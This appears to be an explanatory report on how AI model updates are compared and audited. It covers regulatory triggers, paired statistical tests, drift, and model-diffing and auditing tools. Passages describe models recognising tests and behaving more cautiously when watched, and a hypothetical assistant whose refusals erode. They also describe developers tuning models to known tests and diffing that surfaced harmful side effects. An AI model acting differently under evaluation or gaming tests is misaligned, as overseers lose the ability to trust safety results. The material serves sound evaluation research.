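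Because direct measurement takes effort, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies such as the modification's cost, computation or amount of data. The Commission's one-third compute criterion for outside modifiers is one such proxy. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that these proxies need experimental support, and outline how to get it. For example, researchers could quantize several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how far each capability profile moves, and check whether the number of bits predicts the distance. Kaya found that the number of bits did not predict which copies would refuse differently, which is discouraging, although that result concerned refusals and not capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures because they consider this a policy choice.

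### Comparison as a condition of release

Some designs for more specialised AI make comparison part of the release process. *Phorecaster365* (2026) describes a system for forecasting pharmaceutical sales in which retraining produces only a "candidate". Reviewers compare the candidate with the current model and a fallback, checking for regressions in important segments and forecast periods. The team records who approved the release and on what conditions. It also keeps the old model with its data definitions and calibration, because the model file alone would not reproduce the earlier service. A chatbot developer would need to keep the old prompts and filters for the same reason.

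*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), a paper on medical AI, recommends treating any modification as a new iteration of the model. The company's team then repeats the measurements of fairness, transparency and performance it chose during development, without redoing the whole ethical review. Because there is no threshold, the team has little room to argue that a change is too small to count. This approach is much easier to apply to a model with one job than to a chatbot used for many different tasks.

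*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) suggests how to limit retesting. After a model update, revised prompt or new search index, testers need to reconsider the conclusions that depend on it, but they can often reuse their task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules. How much they retest should depend on the stakes, the breadth of the claim they want to make, and how opaque the change is. Customers therefore have more reason to test an update if the provider hasn't explained what it changed. The paper requires new evidence about outputs when the tested version "changes materially", but "materially" is still vague.

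In the sales and medical designs, the organisation responsible for the model also does the comparing. Abraham and Bucknall would let qualified third parties hold secret test prompts and would protect good-faith benchmarking from legal restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. However, a footnote allows one analysis to cover a broad category of models, so a developer doesn't need a new one for each release. None of these proposals requires an outsider to compare each important update with its predecessor before release.

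### Six changes under four sets of rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a developer has fully assessed a frontier model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, under the EU Code. It considers six changes, each made to the same version, and tests the whole product after each. Assume the three-part system's capability trigger is a change of 5 points on benchmarks or 3 points in the rate of refusing dangerous requests, and its drift trigger is a score of 10.

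| Change | Test result | Anthropic's rule | EU Code | SB 53 | Three-part system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit for shorter answers | Benchmarks down 3, drift 14 | Nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Log entry, new documentation |
| Small fine-tune for a friendlier tone | Refusals down 4, drift 12 | Probably nothing before the next Risk Report | Full assessment before release, if the change is material | Unclear | Full re-evaluation, new documentation |
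| 4-bit quantization | Benchmarks down 1, refusals up 2, drift 6 | Nothing | Probably nothing | Unclear | Nothing |
| Loosened biology filter | Refusals down 1, drift 8 | Usually an entry in the next Risk Report | Full assessment before release, if the earlier justification no longer holds | Probably nothing | Log entry |
| New web search tool | Benchmarks up 4, drift 9 | Probably nothing before the next Risk Report | Full assessment before release, if the change is material | Unclear | Log entry |
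| Further reinforcement learning | Benchmarks up 9, drift 15 | Published analysis, if "significantly more capable" | Full assessment before release, if the change is material | Probably a transparency report by the release date | Full re-evaluation, new documentation |

The SB 53 column is mostly guesswork, because the law doesn't define a "substantially modified" model. The entries for the EU Code depend on the developer's judgement of what is material. Even so, of the four, only the Code clearly requires a full assessment before an update is released.

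The friendlier fine-tune is the best example in favor of judging updates by their effects. It takes little computation and adds no new ability, so Anthropic's capability rule wouldn't apply, but the model now helps with dangerous requests more often.

The three-part system always requires a log entry for a one-line prompt edit, but it requires none for quantization, which rounds every weight in the model, if the test results stay within the thresholds. This gap exists because the list of components covers the software around the model but not the weights. Adding the weights to the list would be an easy fix. The result also depends on the chosen thresholds. If the limit for refusals were 2 points instead of 3, the quantized model would need a full re-evaluation because it refuses slightly more often.

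Anthropic also plans to keep its biology filter at least as robust as the first "Constitutional Classifiers" it deployed against chemical and biological misuse. Comparing the filter with a fixed earlier version prevents a slow decline below that level. But if the current filter is much stronger than the first, the company could weaken it considerably without breaking the commitment.

The web tool shows why the tester has to examine the whole product. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count tools or better prompts as modifications of the underlying model, which makes sense for their legal question. But a safety reviewer who did the same would test the model without its search tool and find no difference.

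### Tuning to known tests

A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them. For example, if a fixed safety test contains 500 dangerous requests and the developer trains on them or on close copies, the model's refusal rate on the test will stay steady even if it falls on other dangerous requests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Abraham and Bucknall raise this objection to their own proposal. They suggest rotating the benchmarks or giving qualified outsiders access to secret prompts, but accept that neither would eliminate the problem.

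Rotating the questions also means that scores on this month's set can't be compared with scores on last month's, so the tester has to run both versions on every new set. The tester can do this only while the predecessor is still available.

Developers can also get around a threshold without meaning to. Suppose an update is bad enough to deserve a full review but has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. If the developer tests ten slightly different candidates like this and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. If the tenth one passes, the engineers might believe they have fixed the problem. A reviewer could guard against this by asking how many candidates the developer tested and giving the chosen one a final test with new prompts.

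The tests also go out of date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting AI evaluations, includes triggers for reconsidering an evaluation, including saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test can't separate them, and contamination, when the questions have got into training data. Either problem can make an update appear harmless.

The Future Society's categories would be easier to game than a test, because the developer writes the changelog and could describe a large gain in capability as a minor performance improvement. It would help to combine the two approaches, so that the category determines the initial level of review and a measured change can raise it.

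### Splitting a large change into small ones

Suppose the developer in the example released its reinforcement learning in three stages, each adding 3 points. If it compared each stage only with the version before it, none would reach the threshold of 5. Abraham and Bucknall don't specify which earlier version their capability threshold is measured from. If it were the last fully evaluated version, as in Anthropic's old rule, the second stage would trigger the re-evaluation.

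The distance measure also matters. If four updates each raise a different domain of the capability profile by 3 points, the largest single difference from the original is still only 3 points, while the sum of the differences, which Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer, is 12. With the sum, the distances between successive versions add up to the distance from the original as long as no update reverses an earlier one, so a regulator could keep a running total from the developer's records. If some updates reverse earlier ones, the total will be too high, which would cause some unnecessary reviews but would not hide a change.

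### Models that keep learning

All these rules assume that a developer finishes one version, tests it and then releases it. In continual learning, the model's weights change while people use it, so there is no separate update to review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot, that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

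CodeBot passes its safety tests and then changes in ways that nobody intended. It learns about hacking from security researchers doing legitimate work. When it refuses a request, users occasionally object that they have a good reason, and some of them do. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less. It might also learn to recognise testers by their formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously with them than with other users. After six months, the original safety report no longer describes the current model.

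The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists several possible responses:

- Regulators could set drift bounds, limits on how far the model may move from its tested state before it needs re-evaluation.
- Developers could log what the model learns, so that investigators can trace a change afterwards.
- Engineers could separate the parts of the model that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn.
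- Regulators could monitor the model continuously instead of approving it once.

Drift bounds come closest to a comparative audit, with the last tested state as the predecessor. The developer could save a copy of the weights every night and run the comparison on it, which would turn continuous learning back into a series of updates. The developer would have to keep the tests out of the learning process, or the model might learn to pass them. Nightly comparison would work less well if each user's copy learned separately, for example on a laptop, since the developer might have no access to those copies and could at best test a sample.

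Separating the parts may be harder, because the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training, and learning can overwrite either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to check whether the mechanisms behind refusal remain intact after each round of learning. If researchers had identified 50 relevant features, they could monitor those instead of testing thousands of prompts. But current methods mostly describe models whose weights don't change, and nobody has mature tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns.

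*Update Opacity* (2026) explains that, for high-risk systems that continue to learn, the AI Act makes special provision for changes the provider determined in advance. But it is difficult to predict how an update will change a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

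In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning had not reached frontier models at scale. Memory features already raise a milder version of the problem. Since July 2026 Claude has read and updated memory entries during conversations, a system that replaced a daily summary, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). This changes what the model reads but not its weights, so Pacchiardi and colleagues would not count it as a change to the model, though they allow that it may change the AI system. A user can also delete a bad memory entry, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from the weights.

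A component trigger would probably require one log entry when the developer launched the memory feature, but none as each user's memories built up. Two users could then get quite different answers from the same snapshot. A developer can partly account for this by giving the old and new versions the same sample memories, including some from long and difficult conversations, before comparing their replies.

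## Comparing the old and new model on the same tests

Once an update has been selected for review, someone has to compare it with the previous version, and the model should be the only thing that differs between the tests. This is hard because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and because an update can make many answers worse while the average score hardly changes.

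### Setting up the experiment

The tester gives both versions the same prompts, with the same system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings. If anything besides the model changes, nobody can tell what caused a difference. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue for comparing the whole deployed system. When an update changes several parts, it makes sense to change them one at a time to find which caused a problem, and also to compare the complete old and new products to see what users will get. The release decision should rest on the comparison of complete products.

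A person or another language model then grades the answers. Graders should not know which version wrote each answer, since an engineer who spent a month on an update may grade it generously. The tester can remove the version names, shuffle the answers and use the same grading model throughout. Graders may still recognize a version by its style, for example if they have noticed that it often mentions goblins.

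Each prompt also needs more than one run. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave small versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. A question counted as reliably changed if its share of correct answers differed between the two models by more than random variation would explain. The usual method, a single run of each model, would have missed 42% of these questions, and 25% of the changes it flagged would have been within random variation. Three runs per question would have been enough for a fairly reliable measurement.

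One answer to each of 2,000 prompts is more informative than ten answers to each of 200, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, recommends treating all the answers to one prompt as a cluster when calculating standard errors. It cites earlier work in which clustered standard errors were sometimes more than three times the usual ones.

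It also helps to run the predecessor twice on the same tests to measure the noise floor, which is how often an unchanged model's answers differ between runs. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found that grouping requests into different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's answers in open-ended chat. If 15% of chat answers change after an update, the update may not be the cause.

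### Negative flips

A negative flip is a prompt that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates of small open models. They used 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions the old version got right | Negative flips | Share of right answers lost |
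|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 | 28.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 | 24.7% |

Llama's average accuracy barely changed, but the new version got 277 of the 951 questions that the old one had answered correctly wrong. It must also have correctly answered about 259 that the old one got wrong, which nearly offset the losses. Even Gemma 2, a large improvement on its predecessor, got wrong about a quarter of the questions the earlier model had answered correctly. A business that had tested its product on those questions would have had a lot to recheck after any of these updates.

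These rates are probably higher than a customer would see in ordinary use. The models did poorly on this test, so some of the old model's right answers must have been lucky guesses, and Sheng and Lu ran each model only once per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 3 answered incorrectly only 31 (2.6%) of the 1,196 problems that Qwen 2.5 had got right.

Cacioli's repeated runs give a better idea of how much of this is real. Across all 2,000 questions, Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 11.0% and reliably worse on 10.3%, with an average gain of 1.6 points. It got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology. The two studies differ on whether the update improved the average score, since they used different question samples and settings. In both studies, the average hides many gains and losses.

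Sheng and Lu tried to predict which prompts would flip using several warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but none worked for every task and every update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three cases they report, because the old model also gets some of those prompts wrong.

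### Twenty changed answers out of 2,000

Suppose a tester gives both versions the same 2,000 prompts and marks each answer as acceptable or a failure. The old version fails 100 prompts and the new one fails 108. Between the old version and the new one, 14 prompts changed from acceptable to failure, and 6 from failure to acceptable. The other 1,980 had the same result for both versions.

A paired test accounts for both versions being given the same prompts. A common choice is McNemar's test, which counts only the 20 prompts whose results changed. If the update made no overall difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a new failure or a fix. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would then be about 12%, so the difference is not significant by the usual 5% standard.

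The tester can also estimate the size of the difference:

- Net rise in failures = (14 − 6) ÷ 2,000 = 0.4 percentage points
- Standard error = √(14 + 6 − 8² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.223 points
- 95% interval = 0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.223, or about −0.04 to 0.84 points

Pairing makes this comparison much more precise. Someone who knew only the totals, 100 and 108, would have to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of prompts. The interval would then run from about −1.0 to 1.8 points, and making it as narrow as the paired interval would take roughly ten times as many prompts.

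The paired interval includes zero, so the developer can truthfully say that it found no significant regression. But suppose it had decided beforehand to accept a rise of no more than 0.5 points, a limit called the margin. In a non-inferiority test, the update passes only if the data rule out a rise larger than the margin. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.223, or about 0.77 points, which is above the margin, so the update fails.

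The two results are consistent because there are too few data to show either that the update is worse or that it is acceptable. The tester could add more prompts, but the number needed depends on how much worse the update really is, if at all. If it changes the result on 1% of prompts but makes no net difference, about 2,500 prompts would give it an 80% chance of passing. If it is really 0.4 points worse, it would need about 62,000 for the same chance, because it is only 0.1 points inside the margin. With that many prompts, the tester would almost certainly also find a significant regression, but one small enough that the company had decided it could accept it.

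### Who has to prove what

A company that releases an update unless someone detects harm has an incentive to test less, because a test with only 50 prompts would hardly ever find a significant regression. Under a non-inferiority rule, a small test makes the update harder to release, so the company has a reason to test more.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give an example in which the true loss is four times the margin and the test is rather noisy. They calculated that a "no detected harm" rule would release the update 56% of the time, and a non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

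They also simulated an update slightly beyond the margin in one area, using 512 test examples per area. The table shows their results beside each rule's verdict in the 2,000-prompt example.

| Release rule | Verdict on the 2,000-prompt update, with a 0.5-point margin | Harmful releases, 1 area | Harmful releases, 32 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release if the measured loss is within the margin | Release (0.4 points) | 41.2% | 40.9% |
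| Release unless the data show a loss beyond the margin | Release | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| Release only if the data rule out a loss beyond the margin | Hold (upper bound 0.77 points) | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The "no detected harm" rule offers little protection, because it let the simulated harmful update through more than nine times out of ten. That update was hard to catch because it was only just over the limit, and the rule would catch a disastrous update more often.

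Non-inferiority tests also block good updates. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but every version they proposed for release failed the test, so the old model stayed in place. They had only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit and a margin of 3 points. By their conservative formula, an update exactly as good as its predecessor would need about 30,000 examples per digit to guarantee an 80% chance of passing.

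For serious harms, the developer should still bear the burden of proof, because it decides how large the test is, knows what it changed, and can usually keep the old version running while it collects more evidence. Applying this standard to everything a chatbot does would stop nearly all updates, so reserving it for a short list of harms makes more sense. Urgent repairs also need a different rule, since blocking one would leave the worse model in use.

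### Choosing the margin

The company has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could see the upper bound of 0.77 in the example, set the margin at 0.8, and release the update.

Statistics can't determine how large a rise in the failure rate to allow, because that depends on how much harm the company will accept in return for the update's benefits. If 1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 had sent one request of the tested kind that week, a half-point rise would have meant 25,000 more failures a week. The margin also has to suit the old failure rate. A 0.5-point margin allows a rise of a tenth if the predecessor fails 5% of the time, but if the predecessor fails 0.1% of the time, it allows the rate to reach six times its old level.

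*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) adds a second condition for medical software. An update must be within the margin on every measure and better than the old version on at least one. A company then can't release an update that is slightly worse on some measures and better on none. For a chatbot, the improvement might be in speed or cost, and the company would have to decide whether that counts.

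### Rare harms

A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If it passes all *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 2,000 prompts, this is 0.15%, or up to 1,500 failures per million similar requests. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level would take about 300,000 trials with no failures.

In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues' method released no harmful updates in 4,000 trials. They report an upper limit of 0.092% rather than a rate of zero. This limit is slightly higher than 3 ÷ 4,000, or 0.075%, because they used a two-sided interval.

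Pairing doesn't help much with rare failures, because hardly any results differ between the two versions. Suppose an update raises the rate of a serious failure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. A tester with 2,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of seeing the new version fail even once, so the two versions will usually tie.

When a failure is rare, testers can use prompts that are much more likely to cause it, such as known jailbreaks. If these raise the new version's failure rate to 5%, 2,000 prompts will produce about 100 failures, enough for a useful comparison. The results don't directly estimate how often the failure will happen in real use, and testers have to assume that a version that does worse on these prompts will also do worse on ordinary ones. This assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks but less so for accidents, which may have quite different causes.

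### Many tests at once

A release usually involves many tests. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% false alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. Chandrahas applied such a correction to published scores for nine models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. With the correction for all 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

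This correction is appropriate for avoiding false alarms, but it further weakens a "no detected harm" gate because the developer needs stronger evidence to stop a release. That is why harmful releases rose from 92.7% to 99.7% in the simulation as the number of areas went from 1 to 32. A non-inferiority gate doesn't need the correction if the update must pass in every area. A harmful update is harmful in at least one area, where it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other tests it takes.

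Requiring an update to pass every test can block harmless updates. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. A company that wants to test in many areas therefore needs more prompts in each area, or wider margins where the harm is minor.

Testing many candidates does need a correction. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the permitted error rate among the candidates, the figure fell to 3.0%.

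### Which earlier version to compare with

A non-inferiority margin permits the same kind of slow decline seen in the chatbot that went from helping with 8 dangerous requests to 58. If the margin is 1 point and each of ten updates makes the model 0.5 points worse, every update can pass when compared with its predecessor, but the final model will be 5 points worse than the original.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A new drug that is slightly worse than the standard treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and the process repeats. Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for software that classifies patients. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The margin was 5 points for each. Every proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25,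 and the measure that fell alternated. Each update stayed within the margin, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Updates kept passing when they were compared only with the latest approved version, and both measures ended well below where they had started.

If each update also had to pass a comparison with a fixed older version, the second of the ten would reach the 1-point limit and the third would clearly exceed it.

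Comparing new models only with a fixed version lets the company lose improvements made after that version, which is also the weakness of Anthropic's commitment on its biology filter. Feng and colleagues simulated a series of proposed models that improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better, and found that this policy did little better than approving every model.

One recommendation is to compare each update with every version approved so far. That may be practical for a medical device with a few updates a year, but not for a company with hundreds. Using only two reference versions, the immediate predecessor and an older baseline, requires fewer comparisons. If the baseline is replaced only when a new version has proved better than it, small losses can't build up unnoticed and most of the gains are protected.

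A tester who uses two reference versions is comparing three models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired approach to more than two models. With six models and 1,497 shared questions, claims about which model was better held up only after the analysis accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

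The tester should also run the older baseline again on current prompts instead of relying on its old score, because people use chatbots for different things from one year to the next. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that standard methods for controlling errors over many approvals assume that the data stay the same. Rerunning the baseline means the company has to keep the old model working for years after customers have stopped using it.

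### Labelling only the disagreements

Human grading is often the most expensive part of a comparison, and much of it is wasted on prompts where both versions give the same answer. Either both are right or both are wrong, so grading them doesn't help determine which version is better. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this observation in a method called DISCERN.

DISCERN runs both versions on the same live requests and counts how often they disagree, which requires no human labels. If they disagree on 0.4% of requests, the new version's accuracy can't be more than 0.4 points lower. If the developer accepts a drop of up to 1 point, the update can pass as soon as the data show that the disagreement rate is below 1%. If the rate is higher, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN uses these labels to estimate the difference in accuracy. The developer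 can check the results continuously and stop at any time, whereas stopping an ordinary test when the results happen to look good lets too many bad updates pass.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. With a margin of 1 point, 56% of the acceptable updates in the main experiment passed without any human labels. Among those where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of requests, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling requests at random. It raised the alarm in 651 of 660 test runs where the update was at least 2 points worse, with no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

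Disagreement alone would not have reliably indicated harm. Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits usually had almost no effect on accuracy. Another form of compression, which an engineer might also have expected to be safe, typically lowered it by 14 points, and DISCERN detected the loss.

Most of these models were simple classifiers. The 70 pairs of language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and also chose from fixed categories. The guarantee does not cover open-ended answers that a person or another model has to judge. Two chatbot replies almost never match word for word, and comparing their meaning is subject to the 11–21% noise floor that Usama and Qadir found. A substantial update is also meant to change many answers, so it will rarely pass without labels. Usama and Qadir propose certifying only that behaviour outside a declared scope has stayed the same.

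DISCERN can limit the chance of a wrong verdict over an unlimited series of updates by allowing a smaller chance of error in each successive test. But small losses within the margin can still add up. Ten updates could each lose just under 1 point and correctly pass, yet together lose nearly 10 points. A developer that used DISCERN would therefore still need an older baseline.

### Changing the input instead of labelling the output

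Another way to test with fewer labels is to alter a prompt in a way that should not affect the answer, then check whether the answer changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a July 2026 tool that uses this method to compare versions. The tool makes changes such as adding spaces, changing capital letters or introducing typing errors. It uses only examples that both versions classify correctly before they are altered, and flags a regression if the new version is less consistent than the old one on the altered examples.

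The researchers tried Alteron on four versions of a text classifier from the BERT family, an older and much smaller kind of language model. The three updates between them were retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and 8-bit quantization. Alteron found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under its rules. All 16 involved superficial changes such as spaces and capitals. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantization caused only one.

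In the most striking case, retraining raised accuracy on a reasoning test from 46% to 73%. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed that the new version was more sensitive to extra spaces in the input. On the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed correct after extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

Alteron tests classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, so its results are weak evidence of how often chatbot updates cause such problems. The idea should apply to some chatbot behaviour. For example, a tester could send both versions a dangerous request with and without typing errors and compare how often each one refuses. Deciding whether two long pieces of advice are equivalent would be much harder. Alteron also replaces its baseline with each accepted version, so it could miss a slow decline.

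### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. Like the imaginary CodeBot, a capable model may recognise a test and behave more carefully. This matters less if both versions do it equally, because a paired comparison partly cancels out errors they share. But if an update makes the model better at recognising tests, the new version could seem more careful than the old one without being more careful in ordinary use.

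Suppose the old and new versions both give harmful answers in 3% of risky conversations in real use. The old version never recognises a test, while the new one recognises 80% of the test prompts and gives no harmful answers to those. On 2,000 test prompts, the old version would fail about 60 times and the new one about 12. The new version would look much safer, although it would be no safer for users. Even if it were twice as harmful in real use as the old version, it would fail only about 24 test prompts and easily pass the non-inferiority test.

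If the new version recognises test prompts and behaves better on them, adding more prompts only makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Drawing test prompts from real conversations, with users' permission, and running the new version in shadow mode would help. The tester can also write two forms of each prompt, one that is obviously a test and one that looks natural. If the new version behaves much better on the obvious tests than on the natural prompts, and the old version does not, the apparent improvement is suspect. Asking both versions which prompts they think are tests is another easy check, though a model that hides its behaviour from testers might not answer honestly.

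## Searching for changes nobody thought to test

A fixed test set measures only what its designers thought to test. Even a test on the right subject can miss a change if it records too little of each answer. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts in a small Llama model, then gave it a standard personality test in which a model answers yes or no to statements on 135 subjects. The probability of a "yes" moved by about 1.5 percentage points on average. But when the edited model wrote full answers, it often ignored the question and wrote about Albanian or Soviet politics.

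Researchers look for changes nobody thought to test by comparing many answers from the two versions, having an AI agent question both, or examining what has changed inside the models.

### Asking a model to describe the difference

Pope and colleagues published their method in May 2026. It automates what a patient reader might do with two piles of answers:

1. Both versions answer the same prompts with the same settings. The researchers group the prompts by topic and set some aside for checking.
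2. A strong model, GPT-5, reads 20 answers from each version on one topic and describes how they differ in about 100 words.
3. A cheaper model gets this description and one new answer at a time, with no label to show which version wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the old version.
4. GPT-5 summarises the descriptions that pass the check into a few themes.

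The check produces a number called the AUC, which is the chance that a random answer from the old version scores higher than a random answer from the new one. An AUC of 0.5 means the description is useless for telling the versions apart, and 1 means it always separates them. Each description gets between 80 and 400 of these blind scores. Because the method tests many descriptions, the researchers apply a correction designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the descriptions that pass, on average.

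They first tried it on differences they had created themselves. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to answer like a person with a particular trait, such as being Hindu or wanting to be rich, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each of 36 traits, using prompts about the other 35. Of these topics, 65% produced a description that matched the hidden trait. The rate was 86% for Hinduism but only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which Gemini rarely expressed even when instructed to. Every run produced at least one matching description, but this is weaker evidence because each run had up to 35 chances to succeed. If the model that judged the matches had wrongly said yes only 5% of the time, a run would still have had an 83% chance of at least one false match.

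The researchers then compared three real modified models with their originals, using personality statements, sentence openings from Wikipedia and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many descriptions passed the check, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (of 135) | Sentence openings (of 50) | Misconception questions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
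| Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 8B with ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning worked through problems step by step, as intended. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and was more supportive of human oversight, though nobody had specifically aimed for either change. The edited model's interest in Albania probably came from one of the ten facts, which placed a man's death in Tirana, the Albanian capital. More worryingly, the model also became more willing to justify harm and deception. The model that had forgotten Harry Potter seemed unchanged on personality questions, but when completing sentences about real people and things, it more often left blanks or got facts wrong.

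Pope and colleagues take the zero in the bottom row as evidence that their method doesn't report differences that aren't there. The result is encouraging, but the two models did differ, so it isn't a pure test of false alarms. A cleaner test would compare two batches of answers from the same unchanged model, because any difference that passed would be a false alarm.

The results also depend on which model does the blind scoring. For the edited Llama, an average of 29 descriptions per prompt set passed with Qwen as the scorer, 17 with GPT-5-nano and 14 with Gemini. All three scorers ranked the modified models in the same order, so the method seems more reliable for telling a large change from a small one than for producing a definitive list of changes. A description that passes may also be partly wrong, because it only has to help a model guess which version wrote an answer, and many descriptions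 combine several differences in tone and content.

The method's biggest weakness is that it can miss rare behaviour. If the new version does something in 1% of its answers, there is only an 18% chance that the 20 answers shown to GPT-5 include an example. Even if they do, and GPT-5 describes the behaviour perfectly, the AUC will be only about 0.505 if the old version never does it. The lowest AUC that passed in these experiments was about 0.57. Grouping prompts by topic helps if the behaviour is concentrated in one topic and the prompt set includes that topic.

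### A real update to Gemini

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on a real product update. They sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and to a September 2025 preview. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences together. The researchers then checked the resulting descriptions on 500 new prompts.

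The researchers found changes that Google had not documented. The stable version was more conversational, while the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. They confirmed this by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. This required only API access, so a customer could do it.

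For each description, Kempf and colleagues report how often the behaviour occurs in either version's answers and, separately, how often the description then identifies the right version. When they tested a Qwen model that earlier researchers had trained on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but it identified the right model in all 17. A single combined score could have hidden this difference, the most important one between the two models, because the behaviour was so uncommon.

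In their other test, the search missed the main change. Earlier researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. The search found shorter answers and more factual errors, which were real side effects of the training, but not the assumption itself. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers, because few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. A tester who suspected such a change could write better prompts, but would then no longer be searching for unexpected changes. Kempf and colleagues suggest using their method alongside established tests before releases, but don't consider it proven enough to serve as a safety audit by itself.

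*BehaviorBox* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models give to the words of existing texts, and looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other. It found that the gap between two models' average scores was a poor indicator of how many distinct differences they had. The method needs word probabilities, which some commercial APIs do not provide. How well a model predicts existing text is also only indirectly related to how it treats users as a chatbot.

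### Sending an agent to investigate

An auditing agent is an AI model that tests another model by talking to it. Anthropic open-sourced one called Petri in October 2025. A tester supplies a short scenario, such as an employee asking for help to hide a mistake. The agent then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model uses, and a separate judge model scores the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version developed with the UK AI Security Institute's Red Team, comes with more than 170 scenarios. Outsiders can use it with only API access to the model they are testing.

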